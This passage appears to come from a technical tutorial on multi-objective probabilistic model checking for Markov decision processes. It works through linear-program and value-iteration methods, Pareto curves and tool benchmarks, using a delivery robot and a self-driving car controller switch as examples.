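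The next step is to run all k automata alongside the MDP. A state of the resulting product has the form (s, q₁, …, qₖ), where s is a state of the MDP and qᵢ is the current state of the ith automaton. If action a leads from s to s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), then in the product it leads from (s, q₁, …, qₖ) to (s′, q₁′, …, qₖ′) with the same probability, where qᵢ′ is the state that the ith automaton enters when it reads the labels of s′. The automata add no choices or chance events, so each strategy for the product corresponds to a strategy for the original MDP with the same satisfaction vector.

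For the delivery robot, the automaton for G ¬collision records whether the robot has collided, and the automaton for F depot records whether it has reached the depot. Each product state therefore gives the robot's location and which of the four combinations of these facts holds.

### What a strategy can satisfy by staying in one place

Whether a Rabin automaton accepts a run depends only on the states that the run visits infinitely often. Under any strategy, these states and the actions taken infinitely often form an end component of the product with probability 1. We can therefore consider separately which end component a run eventually stays in and which specifications it can satisfy there.

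There may be exponentially many end components, but it is enough to look at the maximal ones, which are not part of any larger end component. The union of two overlapping end components is also an end component, so the maximal ones do not overlap. A polynomial-time algorithm finds them all.

For each maximal end component and each subset I of the specifications, we test whether a strategy can stay inside the component and satisfy everything in I with probability 1. A strategy that keeps choosing at random among the actions that stay inside an end component visits all of its states infinitely often. The maximal end component therefore passes the test if it contains an end component (possibly itself) that, for each specification in I, includes at least one state of K and none of L for some pair (K, L) of that specification.

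To search for a suitable end component, we choose one pair for each specification in I and delete every state in any chosen L. We then compute the maximal end components of what remains and check whether any contains a state from every chosen K. If none does, we try another choice of pairs. The number of choices can grow exponentially with the number of specifications, and Baier and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable end component exists is NP-complete.

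One of their examples shows why we have to test subsets of the specifications, not just single ones. A maximal end component consists of two states, s₁ and s₂. The first specification holds if the run visits s₁ infinitely often, and the second holds if the run avoids s₁ from some point on. A strategy can satisfy the first by returning to s₁ repeatedly, or the second by staying in s₂, but no run can satisfy both, so the component passes the test for {1} and for {2} but fails it for {1, 2}.

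### Collapsing the components

We now replace each maximal end component with a single state, keeping only the actions that can leave the component. This loses no generality, because a strategy can reach any state of the component from any other with probability 1, and so can use any of these actions.

For each subset I that passed the test, we add an absorbing state ⊥_I and a new action, "settle for I", which leads from the collapsed component to ⊥_I with probability 1. The action represents staying in the component forever and satisfying the specifications in I. The target set Gᵢ for specification i contains every state ⊥_I with i ∈ I. Baier and colleagues prove that some strategy for the product meets the thresholds exactly when some strategy for the collapsed MDP reaches each Gᵢ with at least the required probability. Because each run can enter only one absorbing state, we can also use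 the construction to calculate how likely a run is to satisfy several specifications together.

In the two-state example from the previous section, with the specifications G F P₁ and G F P₂, each state forms its own component. After collapsing, the strategy can either settle for {1} in P₁ or move to P₂, where it can only settle for {2}. Choosing each option with probability 0.5 gives the vector (0.5, 0.5). This strategy is memoryless, although the corresponding strategy for the original MDP is not.

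### When all the specifications are about safety

The construction is much simpler if every specification has the form G ¬bad. Each specification's automaton then has only two states, "intact" and "violated", and never leaves "violated". The product state is a pair (s, V), where V is the set of specifications violated so far. With two specifications, the product consists of four copies of the MDP, and a run moves to another copy only when it violates a specification for the first time.

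Searching for suitable subsets is also unnecessary. V can only grow, but a run inside an end component can always return to earlier states, so V stays the same there. An end component in copy V therefore satisfies exactly the specifications not in V. Reachability specifications work the same way, with a record of the targets already reached.

In general there are 2ᵏ copies, but fewer are enough if some violations imply others. Suppose a robot should keep at least 1 metre from people with very high probability and at least 2 metres with a lower probability. Coming within 1 metre violates both specifications, so it is enough to record the smallest limit violated so far, if any, and k limits need only k + 1 copies. *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes* (Randour, Raskin and Sankur, 2014) uses this to solve such problems in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and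 the number of limits.

In their version, a strategy may enter an absorbing state as soon as it can keep to a limit with certainty, without waiting for the run to settle in an end component. This doesn't lower any probability, because a run that never reaches such a position violates the limit with probability 1.

### Counting visits

After these steps, every specification requires reaching one of several absorbing states. For each action a in each non-target state s, the linear program has a variable y(s, a), the expected number of times the strategy takes a in s. It also has a variable y(v) for each target state v. All variables must be at least 0.

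Let α(s) be the probability that the run starts in s, which is 1 for the starting state and 0 for every other state. The main constraints are

Σ y(s, a) = α(s) + Σ P(s′, a′, s) · y(s′, a′) for every state s that is not a target, and

y(v) = Σ P(s′, a′, v) · y(s′, a′) for every target v.

The sum on the left runs over the actions in s, and the sums on the right run over all state-action pairs (s′, a′) outside the targets. Under the first constraint, the flow out of s equals the flow into it plus the probability of starting there. This holds for any strategy with finite visit counts, because the run has to leave s as often as it starts there or arrives.

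A run can enter an absorbing state at most once, so the average number of times it enters v is the probability of reaching v. The probability of satisfying specification i is therefore the sum of y(v) over all v in Gᵢ. An achievability query requires each sum to be at least rᵢ. In a numerical query, we leave out one threshold and maximise the corresponding sum. If a probability must be strictly greater than rⱼ, Etessami and colleagues require the sum to be at least rⱼ + z, maximise the new variable z, and check whether the maximum is positive.

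The same variables also give expected totals. If taking a in s uses c(s, a) units of energy, the expected total is the sum of c(s, a) · y(s, a). *Quantitative Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) uses this to combine temporal specifications with limits on expected totals. In its example, a machine must complete two jobs. Working fast takes 1 unit of time and 20 of energy, but fails with probability 0.1. Working slowly takes 3 units of time and 10 of energy, and never fails. If the machine must finish with probability 1 and use at most 20 units of energy on average, the shortest expected time is 6, because the energy limit only allows it to do both jobs slowly.

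### Keeping the counts finite

Visit counts can be infinite. Suppose the starting state has an action that leads straight back to it, and a strategy always takes this action. The strategy is valid, but the balance equation becomes y = 1 + y, which no real number satisfies.

Etessami and colleagues deal with this by preprocessing the MDP. They search its graph for every state from which no target can be reached and delete these states. Flow that would have entered them leaves the program. A strategy may still loop forever in states from which it could reach a target. Replacing it with one that has a positive chance of reaching a target can only raise the probabilities, so the new strategy still meets any lower bounds that the old one met.

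We can therefore assume that a memoryless strategy has a positive chance of reaching a target from every remaining state. Since there are finitely many states, there are a number d and a probability p > 0 such that, from any remaining state, the run reaches a target or leaves the program within d steps with probability at least p. The expected number of steps is then at most d/p, so every visit count is finite.

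Baier and colleagues collapse the end components first, so in their version a run can loop forever only in the absorbing states.

Forejt and colleagues rule out queries in which a strategy that meets the probability bounds could collect an infinite expected total reward. They describe an MDP in which the controller can enter a loop that earns a reward at every step. A strategy that enters the loop with probability 0.000001 and otherwise satisfies its specification has an infinite expected reward, so it meets every reward threshold while almost always satisfying the specification. Such a result would be useless to a designer and could hide an error in the model.

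### From the numbers back to a strategy

Etessami and colleagues' main theorem about reachability (Theorem 3.2) applies to a preprocessed MDP with absorbing targets and positive thresholds. It proves that the following three statements are equivalent:

1. Some memoryless strategy, possibly randomized, meets all the thresholds.
2. The linear program with these thresholds has a solution.
3. Some strategy of any kind meets all the thresholds.

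The previous section explained why (3) implies (1). To show that (1) implies (2), we set the variables to the strategy's visit counts, which are finite and satisfy the balance equations.

To get from (2) to (1), we normalise the counts. In each state s with a positive count, the strategy chooses a with probability

σ(s)(a) = y(s, a) / Σ y(s, a′),

where the sum runs over all the actions in s. In every other state it can choose anything, because its runs never get there. The proof then has to show that this strategy really produces the probabilities in the solution. A solution may contain flow that goes round a loop and has nothing to do with any run. However, no flow from the starting state can enter a loop from which none leaves, since the balance equations would fail there. On the states from which flow does reach a target, the equations have only one solution for the given strategy, so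 the numbers must be its true visit counts.

Three further translations turn the memoryless strategy into a strategy for the original MDP. When the memoryless strategy leaves a collapsed component, the controller first goes to the state where the chosen exit is. When the memoryless strategy settles for I, the controller stays in the end component found for I, repeatedly choosing at random among the actions that remain inside it. The controller also runs the k automata to track the current product state. The automata and the record of where it has settled are finite, so the controller needs only finite memory.

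### The robot's linear program

Suppose the robot starts in a waiting state in front of the three routes. At each step the way becomes clear with probability 1/2, and otherwise the robot waits another step. Despite the loop, this state is not an end component, because the robot cannot choose to stay there. We can treat the four outcomes of the routes as absorbing states. The outcome "neither" belongs to no target set, so we leave it out of the program.

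Let w be the visit count of the waiting state and let a, b and c be the visit counts of the actions that choose routes A, B and C. The variables y₁₂, y₁ and y₂ are the probabilities that a run satisfies both specifications, only the first and only the second. With both thresholds at 0.845, the program is

w = 1 + ½w

a + b + c = ½w

y₁₂ = 0.70a + 0.70b + 0.84c

y₁ = 0.25a + 0.05b

y₂ = 0.05a + 0.25b

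y₁₂ + y₁ ≥ 0.845

y₁₂ + y₂ ≥ 0.845

with all variables at least 0. The first equation gives w = 2, so on average the robot spends two steps waiting. The second then gives a + b + c = 1, because the robot chooses a route exactly once.

One solution is a = b = 0.5 and c = 0, the fair coin from the previous section. Other solutions can include route C, which does not meet the thresholds by itself. Adding the last two inequalities gives 1.70(a + b) + 1.68c ≥ 1.69, so c can be as large as 0.5. The operator can send half of all deliveries along route C if the others are split equally between A and B. For a numerical query, we could require a probability of at least 0.9 for avoiding collisions and maximise the probability of reaching the depot. The maximum is 0.8, with a = 0.75 and b = 0.25.

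Now suppose the robot can also park in the waiting state indefinitely. The waiting state becomes an end component, and a robot that stays there forever never collides or arrives. The construction replaces the parking action with "settle for {1}", where specification 1 is G ¬collision. If t is the visit count of this action, the first equation becomes w + t = 1 + ½w, where w now counts only the steps on which the robot tries to set off.

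This makes it possible to avoid collisions with probability 0.96, which no mixture of routes achieves. The best strategy has t = 0.2, w = 1.6 and a = 0.8, and it reaches the depot with probability 0.8 · 0.75 = 0.6. Normalising gives a probability of 0.2 / (1.6 + 0.2) = 1/9 for settling each time the robot is in the waiting state. This is less than 0.2, the probability of settling over the whole run, because the robot may be in that state several times before the way is clear and chooses again each time.

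### What the method costs

The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP when the specifications are fixed. This case matters most in practice because specifications are usually much smaller than the model.

In the worst case, the size of a deterministic automaton for an LTL formula is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and so are the sizes of the product and the linear program. The same worst case applies to a single LTL specification. Most common specifications are far from it. Formulas of the forms G p, F p, G F p and F G p each need only two automaton states, so k of them multiply the size of the MDP by at most 2ᵏ.

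The extra computation needed for many specifications is harder to avoid. Randour and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This holds even if each specification only requires reaching a target with probability 1, as long as runs can pass through one target on the way to another.

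The proof encodes logical formulas with alternating quantifiers, such as "there is an x such that, for every y, (x or y) and (x or not y)". The controller chooses x by visiting a state "x true" or "x false", and a coin toss chooses y in the same way. Each bracketed clause becomes a target set of the states that make it true, here {x true, y true} and {x true, y false}. Some strategy reaches every target set with probability 1 exactly when the formula is true. In this example the controller only has to make x true, but with many alternations its choices may have to depend on every earlier coin toss.

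Another of their examples shows how much memory the controller can need. A run first goes left or right at random at each of n junctions. It then passes through n more junctions, where the controller must choose the opposite of the direction taken at the matching earlier junction. This requirement can be written as 2n reachability specifications. The controller must remember all n random directions, so it needs 2ⁿ memory states, which is more than a million when n is 20.

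It is computationally easier to handle specifications that require visiting every target infinitely often than those that require visiting each one once. Randour and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for any number of specifications of the form G F p. These specifications don't depend on what the run did before entering an end component, so the strategy doesn't need to remember it. Once inside, the strategy can choose actions at random and visit every state infinitely often, which satisfies every specification whose target lies in the component. The algorithm therefore has to consider only one subset of the specifications per component.

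The method also relies on specifications that a finite automaton can track. Running totals can take infinitely many values, and Randour and colleagues prove that if both gains and losses are possible, no algorithm can solve the problem in general, even with only four totals and a single target set.

### Comparing probabilities with each other

So far, the user has had to set a fixed threshold for each probability. But some requirements compare two unknown probabilities. Suppose pedestrians bear the risk of a collision, customers bear the risk of a failed delivery, and the operator wants these risks to be equal. Fixed thresholds cannot express this requirement, because the operator has no particular common value in mind.

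*Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) studies such comparisons, which it calls relational properties. A relational property can require two probabilities to be equal, to differ by at most ε, or to differ by more than ε. It can also require one to be at least twice the other. The probabilities may come from different starting states or different strategies. More general logics for comparing runs are undecidable on MDPs, but for relational properties each probability can be calculated separately once the strategies are fixed. The predecessor of the 2026 paper, *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability (Extended Version)* (2025), covered only single comparisons of reachability probabilities. The 2026 paper adds combinations of several comparisons, as well as specifications about visiting a target infinitely often.

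For a single comparison, the algorithm finds the smallest and largest values of the difference. For the robot with three routes, the probability of avoiding a collision minus the probability of reaching the depot ranges from −0.20 on route B to 0.20 on route A. Mixtures of these two strategies attain every value in between, so some strategy makes the probabilities equal. But a requirement that they differ by at most 0.1 under every strategy fails, because they differ by 0.20 at both extremes. With several comparisons, each one becomes an objective in a multi-objective query. For the robot, requiring equal probabilities adds the equation y₁ = y₂ to the linear program. This equation simplifies to a = b.

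Equality constraints require some changes to the earlier steps, because a strategy that satisfies a specification with a higher probability than required still meets a lower bound but can violate an equality. For specifications about visiting targets infinitely often, Gerlach and colleagues therefore define each absorbing state to mean that the run visits the targets in this subset infinitely often and all the others only finitely often.

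In one of their examples, computers in a ring pass tokens to their neighbours, and tokens merge when they meet, until only one is left. The usual correctness requirement is that this happens with probability 1. A faulty version in which one computer never passes a token on also meets the requirement, because the last token ends up with that computer and stays there. The relational property that neighbouring computers are equally likely to hold a token infinitely often distinguishes the two versions, because it holds only for the correct one.

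Another example is a coin whose bias may change from toss to toss. John von Neumann's trick for getting a fair result from a biased coin is to toss it twice, take the first result if the two differ, and otherwise start again. If the probability of one side can lie anywhere between 0.59 and 0.61 at each toss, the two final results may no longer be equally likely, but their probabilities differ by at most 0.1 under every strategy.

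The running time is exponential only in the number of different targets, as long as no comparison in a combination requires two probabilities to differ by more than ε. Such a requirement is harder because either probability may be the larger one, so it removes a strip from the middle of the set of possible vectors and generally leaves a set that is not convex. Deciding whether a combination of these requirements can be met is NP-complete, even if all the probabilities concern the same absorbing target. If the search is restricted to pure memoryless strategies, it is also NP-complete to decide whether two reachability probabilities can be equal.

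A strategy that always fails both parties gives them equal risk, so equal risk can still be high. An operator can rule out such strategies by adding thresholds, but requiring exact equality may still exclude an option that is better for everyone. Suppose the robot could use only route A, with the vector (0.95, 0.75), and a poor route D, with (0.70, 0.70). Exact equality would force it to take D every time, although A is better for both pedestrians and customers. If the operator allowed a difference of 0.05, the robot could take route A a quarter of the time, which would give (0.7625, 0.7125).

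## Computing and approximating the Pareto curve

A linear program checks only one list of thresholds at a time, so a user who wants to see the whole trade-off needs the Pareto curve. With two specifications, the curve is a chain of line segments, so a list of its vertices describes it. The delivery robot's curve has only two vertices, A and B, but the curves of some MDPs have too many to list.

### How many vertices there can be

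Etessami and colleagues construct a family of MDPs in which the Pareto curve for an MDP with n states has n^Ω(log n) vertices, even with only two specifications that each require reaching a target. The exponent grows at least in proportion to log n, so the number of vertices eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, and no algorithm can list them all in polynomial time. If the exponent were exactly log₂ n, the curve for an MDP with 1,024 states would have about 10³⁰ vertices.

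The proof starts from a shortest-path problem on a road map where every road has a toll and a travel time. The best route from s to t depends on how much a minute is worth to the driver. As that value rises from zero, the best route changes step by step from the cheapest to the fastest. Earlier work found maps on which it changes n^Ω(log n) times. The junctions of these maps form layers 0 to n, and every road leads from one layer to the next, so every route has n roads.

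Etessami and colleagues turn each junction into a state and each road into an action, and add two absorbing targets, red and blue. Suppose the controller takes the road from u, in layer i, to v. The system moves on to v with probability 1/2, to red with probability r(u, v) and to blue with probability b(u, v). Otherwise the run ends without reaching either target. The two probabilities are

r(u, v) = 2ⁱ · (2h − c(u, v)) / (8h · 2ⁿ) and b(u, v) = 2ⁱ · (2h − d(u, v)) / (8h · 2ⁿ),

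where c and d are the two costs of the road and h is the highest cost of any road. A cheaper road gives a better chance of reaching the target. A run gets as far as layer i with probability 1/2ⁱ, whichever route the controller follows, and the factor 2ⁱ cancels this out. A road therefore counts equally whether it comes early or late. Adding up the n roads of a route π gives

Pr(reach red) = n/(4 · 2ⁿ) − c(π)/(8h · 2ⁿ),

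and the same formula holds for blue with d in place of c. Maximising a weighted sum of the two probabilities is then the same as minimising that weighted sum of the two costs. Since pure memoryless strategies attain every vertex of the Pareto curve, and such a strategy amounts to a route here, each vertex of the map's trade-off curve becomes a vertex of the MDP's.

The vertices in this example are extremely close together. With n = 50 layers, every probability of reaching red is below 0.00000000000002, and no two differ by more than a factor of 2. A designer would lose very little by keeping only a few representative points, and the same idea works for MDPs in general.

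### The ε-approximate curve

For ε > 0, an ε-approximate Pareto curve is a set of achievable vectors that contains, for every achievable vector r, a vector t with r ≤ (1 + ε)t in every coordinate. For the robot, the point (0.85, 0.85) is enough when ε = 0.12, because 1.12 · 0.85 = 0.952 and no strategy satisfies either specification with probability above 0.95. When ε = 0.05, three points are needed.

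Etessami and colleagues prove that, for a fixed list of ω-regular specifications, an algorithm can compute an ε-approximate Pareto curve in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and in 1/ε. They combine their linear program with a 2000 result by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis on linear programs with several objectives.

A grid shows why this is possible. The marks on each axis start at a tiny value and increase by a factor of 1 + ε until they reach 1. The linear program checks whether the thresholds at each grid point are achievable, and only the points that pass are kept. If r is an achievable vector whose entries are all at least the starting value, rounding each entry down to the nearest mark gives a grid point t with t ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε)t, and t is achievable because t ≤ r. The starting value has to be very small, but it needs only polynomially many digits. The number of marks on an axis is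 roughly proportional to the number of digits divided by ε, so with a fixed number of specifications the grid has polynomially many points.

The error in this definition is relative to the probability of success, so it works better when successes are rare than when failures are. Suppose one strategy avoids collisions with probability 0.999 and another with probability 0.9999. With ε = 0.001, the approximation may include the first and omit the second, since 1.001 · 0.999 is greater than 0.9999, although the first is ten times as likely to cause a collision. For a safety specification, ε must therefore be much smaller than the violation probability that the designer cares about, and the running time grows with 1/ε.

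The definition also doesn't take convexity into account. At ε = 0.01, the robot's curve needs 12 separate points, although its two vertices and the segment between them describe it exactly. In 2008, Diakonikolas and Yannakakis improved some of the general results for convex problems, but their work was purely theoretical. The method that model checkers later adopted also relies on convexity.

### Closing in from both sides

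The algorithm of Forejt and colleagues reduces finding the Pareto curve to a series of single-objective problems. After the automaton construction, each specification requires reaching a set of target states. The algorithm gives specification i a nonnegative weight wᵢ, with the weights summing to 1, and assigns a reward of wᵢ the first time the run reaches the ith target set. The expected total reward is then w₁ · Pr_σ(φ₁) + … + wₖ · Pr_σ(φₖ). The weights only set the search direction and need not reflect how much anyone values each specification.

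Value iteration finds a strategy that maximises this reward. Each state s has an estimate x(s), which starts at 0. In every round the algorithm replaces all the estimates according to

x(s) ← max over a of [ reward(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′) ],

until the largest change is below a small number such as 0.000001 (which doesn't strictly guarantee that the estimates are that close to the true values). Take the version of the robot that waits until the way is clear, which happens with probability 1/2 at each step. With weights (0.5, 0.5), the best route is worth 0.85. The estimate for the waiting state rises from 0 to 0.425, 0.6375 and 0.74375, halving its distance from 0.85 each time, and the changes fall below 0.000001 after about 20 rounds.

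The actions that achieve the maximum form a pure strategy. A second series of rounds keeps this strategy fixed and computes the probability of each specification separately. The result is a satisfaction vector q, which provides two pieces of information:

- The point q is achievable. So is every mixture of q with points found earlier, and everything below such a mixture. These vectors form an inner bound on the achievable set.
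- No strategy has a weighted sum above w · q = w₁q₁ + … + wₖqₖ, since q came from maximising it. With two specifications, this rules out everything on the far side of a straight line through q. Together, the lines found so far form an outer bound.

The true curve lies between the two bounds. To draw it for two specifications, the algorithm starts with the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). It then sorts the points it has found and considers each pair of neighbours. The outer bound's lines through these two points cross at a corner. If the corner is further from the inner bound than the user's chosen precision, the algorithm picks the weights that give both neighbours the same weighted sum and maximises that sum. This either finds a point beyond the segment joining the neighbours or shows that there is none, in which case the segment is part of the curve. The algorithm stops when every corner is close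 enough to the inner bound.

For the robot, three maximisations are enough. The table shows the weighted sum for each route.

| Weights | A | B | C | Resulting outer bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.84 | first probability ≤ 0.95 |
| (0, 1) | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.84 | second probability ≤ 0.95 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | sum of both ≤ 1.70 |

After two steps, the inner bound ends at the segment from A to B, while the outer bound still has a corner at (0.95, 0.95). The third step rules out everything above the segment, so the bounds meet and the curve is exact.

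The example of Etessami and colleagues with the vectors (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5) takes longer. The first two steps find (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8). With the weights (4/7, 3/7), both points have a weighted sum of about 0.34, but the third action scores 0.5, so the algorithm adds (0.5, 0.5). Two more maximisations confirm the segments on either side of it, making five steps in total, one for each vertex and segment. A user who can accept a rough curve may stop earlier, since both bounds are valid at every stage.

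### Why Route C never appears

If the first weight is w and the second is 1 − w, route A has the weighted sum 0.75 + 0.2w, route B has 0.95 − 0.2w and route C has 0.84. A's sum is at least 0.85 when w is at least 0.5, and B's is at least 0.85 when w is at most 0.5. One of them therefore always has a higher sum than C, so the algorithm never reports C. The third action in the example above is also a compromise between two extremes, but it lies beyond the segment that joins them, so it has the highest weighted sum for some weights.

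This matters only if the operator rules out randomization. In that case, C belongs on the curve, and the search has to use the slower methods for pure strategies.

No choice of weights makes (0.85, 0.85) the only optimum, because it lies inside the segment between A and B and ties with both at weights (0.5, 0.5). Value iteration then returns A or B, so an operator who wants (0.85, 0.85) has to mix the strategies that achieve them.

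### Thresholds, open quantities and deadlines

An achievability query does not require the whole curve. Given thresholds r, the algorithm looks for weights w that give r a larger weighted sum than every point of the inner bound. If there are none, r lies within the inner bound, and the answer is yes. A strategy can then meet the thresholds by choosing at random, at the start, among the pure strategies that correspond to the points covering r. If such weights exist, the algorithm maximises the weighted sum over all strategies. If the maximum is below w · r, no strategy can meet the thresholds. Otherwise, the algorithm adds the new point to the inner bound and repeats the search.

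If the thresholds for the robot's two specifications are both 0.845, the algorithm can answer yes once it has found A and B, because their midpoint (0.85, 0.85) exceeds both thresholds. The thresholds (0.90, 0.84) lie outside the inner bound, because the mixture of A and B that avoids collisions with probability 0.90 reaches the depot with probability only 0.80. The algorithm then tries the weights (0.5, 0.5). Any strategy that met both thresholds would have a weighted sum of at least 0.5 · 0.90 + 0.5 · 0.84 = 0.87, but the maximum is 0.85. This pair of weights is enough to prove that no strategy meets both thresholds, and anyone can check the proof by solving one single-objective problem.

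Usually many weights separate r from the inner bound, and the choice among them affects the number of steps. Forejt and colleagues begin by putting all the weight on one specification. They then solve a small linear program to find the weights that maximize the margin by which r exceeds the best known point. For the thresholds (0.90, 0.84), this gives weights of exactly (0.5, 0.5), with a margin of 0.02.

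The search always ends, because each new point has a weighted sum of at least w · r and all the earlier points fall short of that. The new point must lie on a face of the polytope that contains none of the earlier points, and there are finitely many faces. But there may be exponentially many, so the method has a worse guarantee than the linear program, which takes polynomial time. The method does perform better on real models.

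In a numerical query, one threshold is left open. The algorithm starts it at the lowest possible value and raises it whenever the inner bound allows, until some weights show that no strategy can do better. Those weights must give the open quantity a positive weight, because otherwise they would not limit how large it can be. For example, if the robot must avoid collisions with probability at least 0.90, the algorithm can raise the threshold for reaching the depot to 0.80 once it has found A and B. The weights (0.5, 0.5) give (0.90, 0.80) a weighted sum of 0.85, which is the maximum for any strategy, so the answer is 0.80. The linear program gave the same result.

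Value iteration also handles deadlines better than linear programming does. For a specification such as "reach the depot within 30 steps", the best action depends on the number of steps left, so a linear program would need a separate copy of the MDP for each number. Value iteration needs only one round per step. If the robot must also avoid collisions forever, the algorithm first computes the best values for the time after the deadline, when only collisions matter. It then works backwards from step 30 to step 1, taking both specifications into account. The resulting strategy may change from step to step until the deadline and is memoryless afterwards.

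The same method covers expected totals, such as energy or time. To keep a quantity small, the algorithm gives it a negative reward. Forejt and colleagues do not allow positive and negative rewards in the same query without a deadline, because mixing them makes value iteration unreliable. For probabilities, we can easily avoid mixing signs by replacing an upper bound on the probability of reaching a state with a lower bound on the probability of avoiding it.

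### The 2012 experiments

Forejt and colleagues added the algorithm to PRISM and compared it with an earlier implementation based on linear programming. They used a 2.66 GHz PC with 8 GB of memory. The table gives the times for some of their numerical queries, all with two objectives.

| Model | States | Linear programming | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus protocol, 3 processes | 61,017 | 144.06 s | 0.87 s |
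| Consensus protocol, 3 processes | 181,129 | out of memory | 2.83 s |
| Network address configuration | 29,572 | 5.25 s | 1.69 s |
| Team formation | 96,665 | 11.57 s | 1.08 s |
| Team formation | 907,993 | out of memory | 5.66 s |
| Task scheduler | 31,965 | 59.15 s | 6.10 s |
| Task scheduler | 2,457,510 | out of memory | 3,938.94 s |

Where both methods finished, value iteration was between 3 and about 165 times faster than linear programming. It also solved models about 20 times larger than any that linear programming could handle. It took under five seconds on a power-management model with deadlines of 100 to 300 steps, which the older implementation could not handle. The model has only 636 states, but a linear program would have needed a copy of it for each step, or about 190,000 states for 300 steps.

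Numerical queries took only 2 to 8 maximisations, and full curves for two objectives took at most 11, at a precision of 0.0001. Curves for three objectives needed more. The largest team-formation model took 6 points and 13 seconds with two objectives, but 57 points and 142 seconds with three. None of these curves was close to the worst case, which depends on a carefully constructed map. The benchmarks do not rule out other practical models with many more vertices, particularly with more than three objectives.

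### What the tools support now

PRISM still offers both methods. Value iteration is the default, and it has a variant called Gauss–Seidel, which uses each new estimate immediately rather than in the next round. Users can switch to linear programming, but it does not support deadlines or Pareto queries.

Volk and colleagues report that Storm handles all three kinds of query, with a default precision of 0.000001, but can't extract a strategy for every type of property. A user may therefore get the numbers without a controller that attains them.

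*Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards*, by Quatmann and Katoen, extends the 2012 algorithm to long-run averages, such as the average energy use per hour of a machine that never stops. Their version, built on Storm, can combine these averages with expected totals. It also works for Markov automata, which extend MDPs with random delays in continuous time.

### Switching between controllers in a self-driving car

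*Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Su, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to a neural network that learned to drive by trial and error in a simulator. The simulator paused while the network computed its next action, but real traffic keeps moving, so a slow sensor or processor can make the action out of date. On a simulated highway, the car's probability of leaving its lane was 0.0001 without delays, 0.23 with a fixed delay of 0.2 seconds, and 0.63 with a fixed delay of 0.5 seconds.

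Their remedy is a switch that hands control to a simpler, rule-based controller when the delay becomes too long. The designer chooses how long to wait (0.1 or 0.2 seconds) and which of two rule-based controllers to use. The switch may choose among these four settings at random, and may choose differently at different times. Su and colleagues model it as an MDP with four objectives, all to be kept low. One is the expected cost of the controllers, which is higher for the rule-based ones. The others are the probabilities of being less than 14.5 seconds from a collision, of following the car in front by less than 4.0 seconds, and of leaving the lane. In effect, these three probabilities are averages over the steps of a drive, not the probability that a whole drive is free of such events.

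Su and colleagues introduce the convex query, in which the user sets hard limits for some or all of the objectives and provides a convex function that measures how bad a vector is, such as its squared distance from a target. The tool finds the achievable vector within the limits that is least bad according to the function. For the robot, a user could ask for the achievable vector closest to the unachievable target (0.90, 0.84). The answer is (0.88, 0.82), which the robot achieves by taking route A with probability 0.65 and route B otherwise.

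Like the 2012 algorithm, this one keeps an inner and an outer bound, but it chooses its weights differently. In each round it finds the best point of the outer bound that satisfies the hard limits, then the point of the inner bound closest to it. The direction from the inner point to the outer one gives the next weights, some of which may be negative because the limits can be lower or upper bounds. If no point of the outer bound satisfies the limits, the query is infeasible. If the inner point satisfies the limits and is almost as good as the outer one, the algorithm returns the inner point and the mixture of strategies that produces it.

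In the case study, an achievability query showed that the switch could keep the cost below 2.0 and the three probabilities below 0.040, 0.23 and 0.174. The stricter limits 1.9, 0.035, 0.22 and 0.169 could not all be met, so Su and colleagues looked for the achievable vector with the smallest mean squared distance from them. The result satisfies the limits on cost and following distance and narrowly misses the other two, with a probability of 0.172 for leaving the lane. This measure treats a deviation of 0.01 in the cost the same as one in a probability, although the cost is on a different scale. They mention that a weighted version is possible.

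They then tested the resulting switch in the simulator, with random delays averaging 0.2 seconds. Compared with the network alone, the probability of being too close to a collision fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the probability of following too closely fell from 0.50 to 0.22. However, the probability of leaving the lane rose from 0.12 to 0.17. These figures agree well with the model's predictions, but many of the model's transition probabilities came from simulations in the same environment, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

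The switch increased lane departures at every average delay tested, from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. At 0.1 seconds it also slightly increased the probability of being too close to a collision, so a car with short delays might be safer without the switch. Su and colleagues explain that their rule-based controllers use only the distance and time to other vehicles. The model checker found a good compromise among the four available settings, but none of them kept the car in its lane well.

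Their tool, MOPMC, runs value iteration on a graphics processor. This suits problems with many objectives, because once the strategy is fixed, the processor can compute the values of all the objectives in parallel. On a version of the switch model with 1.9 million states, MOPMC answered an achievability query in 16 seconds, compared with 21 for Storm and 96 for PRISM. MOPMC answered a convex query in 92 seconds.

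The differences grew with the number of objectives. On a model built to test this, Storm's time rose from 0.8 seconds with six objectives to 151 seconds with nine, and with ten it exceeded the 1,000-second limit. With 100 objectives, PRISM took 50 seconds and MOPMC took 2. MOPMC doesn't offer Pareto queries, which Su and colleagues consider practical only for a very small number of objectives.

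## How far a computed guarantee can be trusted

A model checker may report that a strategy avoids collisions with probability at least 0.95. The accuracy of that figure depends on the program that computed it and on the transition probabilities in the model. If the model is too large to build, the program has to estimate the figure from simulated runs, which adds sampling error.

### When value iteration stops too early

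*The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) reports that most programs in tool competitions use variants of value iteration. These usually stop when the estimates change by less than 0.000001 in one round, but the estimates can still be far from the true values at that point.

Suppose the delivery robot's way becomes clear with probability p at each step, and the best route is then worth v. The estimate for the waiting state starts at 0, and each round multiplies its distance from v by 1 − p. Therefore

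remaining error = last change · (1 − p)/p.

With p = 1/2, the error equals the last change. With p = 0.001, the error is 999 times the last change, so the algorithm stops with an error of about 0.001. With p = 0.000001 and v = 0.85, the first update raises the estimate by only 0.00000085, so the algorithm stops with an answer of almost 0 instead of 0.85.

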